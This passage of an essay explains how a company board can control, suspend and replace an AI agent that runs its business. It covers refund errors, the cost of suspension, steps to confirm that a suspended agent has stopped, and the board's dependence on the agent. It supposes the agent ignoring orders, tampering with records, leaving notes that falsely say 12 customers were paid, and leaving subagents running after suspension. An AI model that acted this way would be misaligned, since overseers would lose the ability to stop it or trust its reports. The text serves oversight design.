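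Suppose that subagent also handled 5,000 refunds for returned goods. The auditor checks 200 at random and finds that three customers were never paid. Her best estimate is that 75 customers went unpaid in total, but she can be 95% confident only that the number is no higher than about 190.

### Paying the customers and deciding what the agent may still do

Customers shouldn't have to wait for the investigation. Saving the records takes hours, and the directors can then sign a payment file for the 240 customers and send it directly to the bank. Before paying, the bank has to block the agent from paying the same people, or the company could pay another $7,200 by mistake. The bank then refunds the 90 customers with working cards, and an outside mailing firm mails refund checks to the other 150. The authority to pay refunds under order 48 ends on 15 January, so the directors need to pass a new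 order if that date has passed. The auditor confirms the payments with the bank, and the agent has no part in reporting them.

The remedy for the agent depends on the cause. For the 150 customers, the company repairs the transfer route. For the 78, it adds an instruction that the agent must treat every customer number as a separate customer. The 12 unexplained cases require a decision about how much authority the agent should keep.

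Suppose suspending the agent would cost the company $15,000 a day in lost profit, and the agent can spend up to $20,000 a day. If the board considers only money, and the agent would misspend either its whole limit or nothing, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 75% (15,000 ÷ 20,000). Cutting the limit to $2,000 is better at most levels of suspicion, because the company keeps trading and can lose at most $2,000 a day.

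This calculation leaves out harm that involves no payment, such as sending false statements to the tax office. If the auditor finds that the agent tampered with records, the board should suspend the agent regardless of the lost profit. The board should replace the agent if the fault returns after a correction or if nobody can explain it.

Some of these steps can be automatic, such as the bank lowering the agent's limit when nobody answers an alarm. The law firm Snell & Wilmer advises brokerage firms to make sure an AI system's automatic responses to security threats are logged, supervised and reversible. A monitor that wrongly freezes the wholesaler's account could stop wages and supplier payments, so a named person must be able to undo the freeze quickly.

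### Checking that a suspended agent has stopped

Telling the agent to stop is not enough, since the board is suspending it because it may not follow orders. The people who control its access have to remove it:

1. One director signs the suspension. Lifting it takes three signatures, because a needless suspension usually does less damage than a late one.
2. The bank and the card processor cancel the agent's credentials and any open payment mandates. The firms that host its email and the web shop do the same.
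3. The company's lawyer tells suppliers that the agent can no longer place orders. A supplier that hasn't heard this may be able to hold the company to a new order.
4. The auditor tries a canceled credential. She uses it to move $1 between the company's own accounts, a payment that the bank would have accepted the day before. A refused payment to a stranger would prove little, because the bank might have refused it anyway.
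5. An engineer looks for subagents that are still running. The cloud provider can list active programs and scheduled tasks, and the model provider's usage records should fall to zero.
6. For the next week, the auditor checks the bank statement, new supplier invoices and the list of sent emails for anything the agent did after the suspension.

The board should have the credential tested again the next day, because changing a password doesn't always end an open session. Searching for subagents is just as necessary, because a helper like the hourly one GPT-6 Astra set up could keep working after the lead agent has stopped.

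The gateway between the agent and the bank can also enforce the suspension. In the design by Rhodes and Kang, the authority behind each order can be revoked, and the gateway checks for a revocation before every action, not just at the start of a job. If the authority were revoked halfway through a batch of payments, the gateway would stop the agent at the next one. Payments already made would remain valid, and the company would have to recover any wrong ones separately.

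The board should rehearse all this before a real emergency. Suppose that in the first rehearsal the bank cuts off the agent within four minutes, but one subagent keeps changing prices for three hours because it has its own login to the web shop. At the agent's usual rate of 4,000 actions a day, that is enough time for 500 actions. The company can fix the login that week instead of learning about the problem from its customers in a real emergency.

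Sharma recommends another exercise, in which management has to defend one of an agent's high-stakes decisions as if in court. He argues that the system should not be operating if the company's leaders can't trace the decision to defined objectives and a human intention. The wholesaler's directors could try this with the 12 unexplained refunds.

### Who runs the company in the meantime

Somebody has to pay wages, ship orders and answer customers while the agent is suspended. Most of the agent's 4,000 daily actions may be able to wait or be handled by ordinary software. If 400 need a person and each takes three minutes, the work takes 20 hours, about a day's work for three people. The board could keep an interim manager and two assistants on standby through an outside firm. They would need their own logins, a current list of suppliers and unfinished orders, and written instructions that the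 agent doesn't control.

An AI agent from another developer could do some of this work under low spending limits. Restoring an earlier copy of the suspended agent is quicker and may be safe if the fault came from a recent false note in its memory. It won't help if the fault is in the model itself.

A replacement agent built on the same model may repeat the failure. Products with different names can share a model, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 do. Even a model from another developer would fail to pay the 150 customers if the payment system still rejected bank transfers. The auditor should therefore give each candidate the same refund order in a simulated company, with shared addresses, expired cards and a shortage of cash, and compare its mistakes with the old agent's.

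The handover can also pass the fault to the new agent. If the new agent receives the old one's notes, it will read that the 12 customers have been paid. It should start from the bank's file, the suppliers' own statements and the signed orders, and treat the old notes as claims to check.

### A right to dismiss that the board cannot use

A board's power over its chief executive rests on being able to dismiss him. The wholesaler's directors have the legal right to vote to dismiss the agent at any time. But suppose installing and testing a replacement takes 30 days, and the company's largest customers would leave after ten days without deliveries. Dismissing the agent would then lose the company those customers, so the directors would probably accept its explanation for the 12 refunds even if they had doubts.

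Companies also depend on human executives, but a departing executive usually leaves behind staff who know how the business works. An AI-run company may have no staff, and its dependence on the agent can grow without any decision by the board. The agent may negotiate prices that it records only in its own notes, or write software that nobody else has read. The standby contract may lapse because nobody has needed it for a year.

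Dependence on the agent also weakens the board's other controls. A threat to reduce the agent's authority has little force if the company can't operate without that authority. A standby team that cut the cost of a suspension from $15,000 to $3,000 a day would give the board reason to suspend the agent once the chance of misuse reached 15%, instead of 75%.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill for AI-run companies, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), addresses part of this problem. An applicant would have to describe how it could promptly stop unauthorized activity by its agent, and how it would meet or transfer its obligations if officials suspended the test. The applicant would also have to swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. The wholesaler's board could adopt the same requirements voluntarily, though rehearsing a termination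 is better evidence of that ability than a sworn statement.

Running the company without the agent for one day each quarter would take three people a total of 96 hours a year, or $3,840 at $40 an hour, plus the standby firm's fee and any lost sales. The board would learn which passwords are missing, which suppliers deal only with the agent and which programs nobody else can operate. One-day tests will miss problems with work that comes up only a few times a year, such as tax returns and contract renewals, so the interim manager should also do each of those jobs once without the agent.
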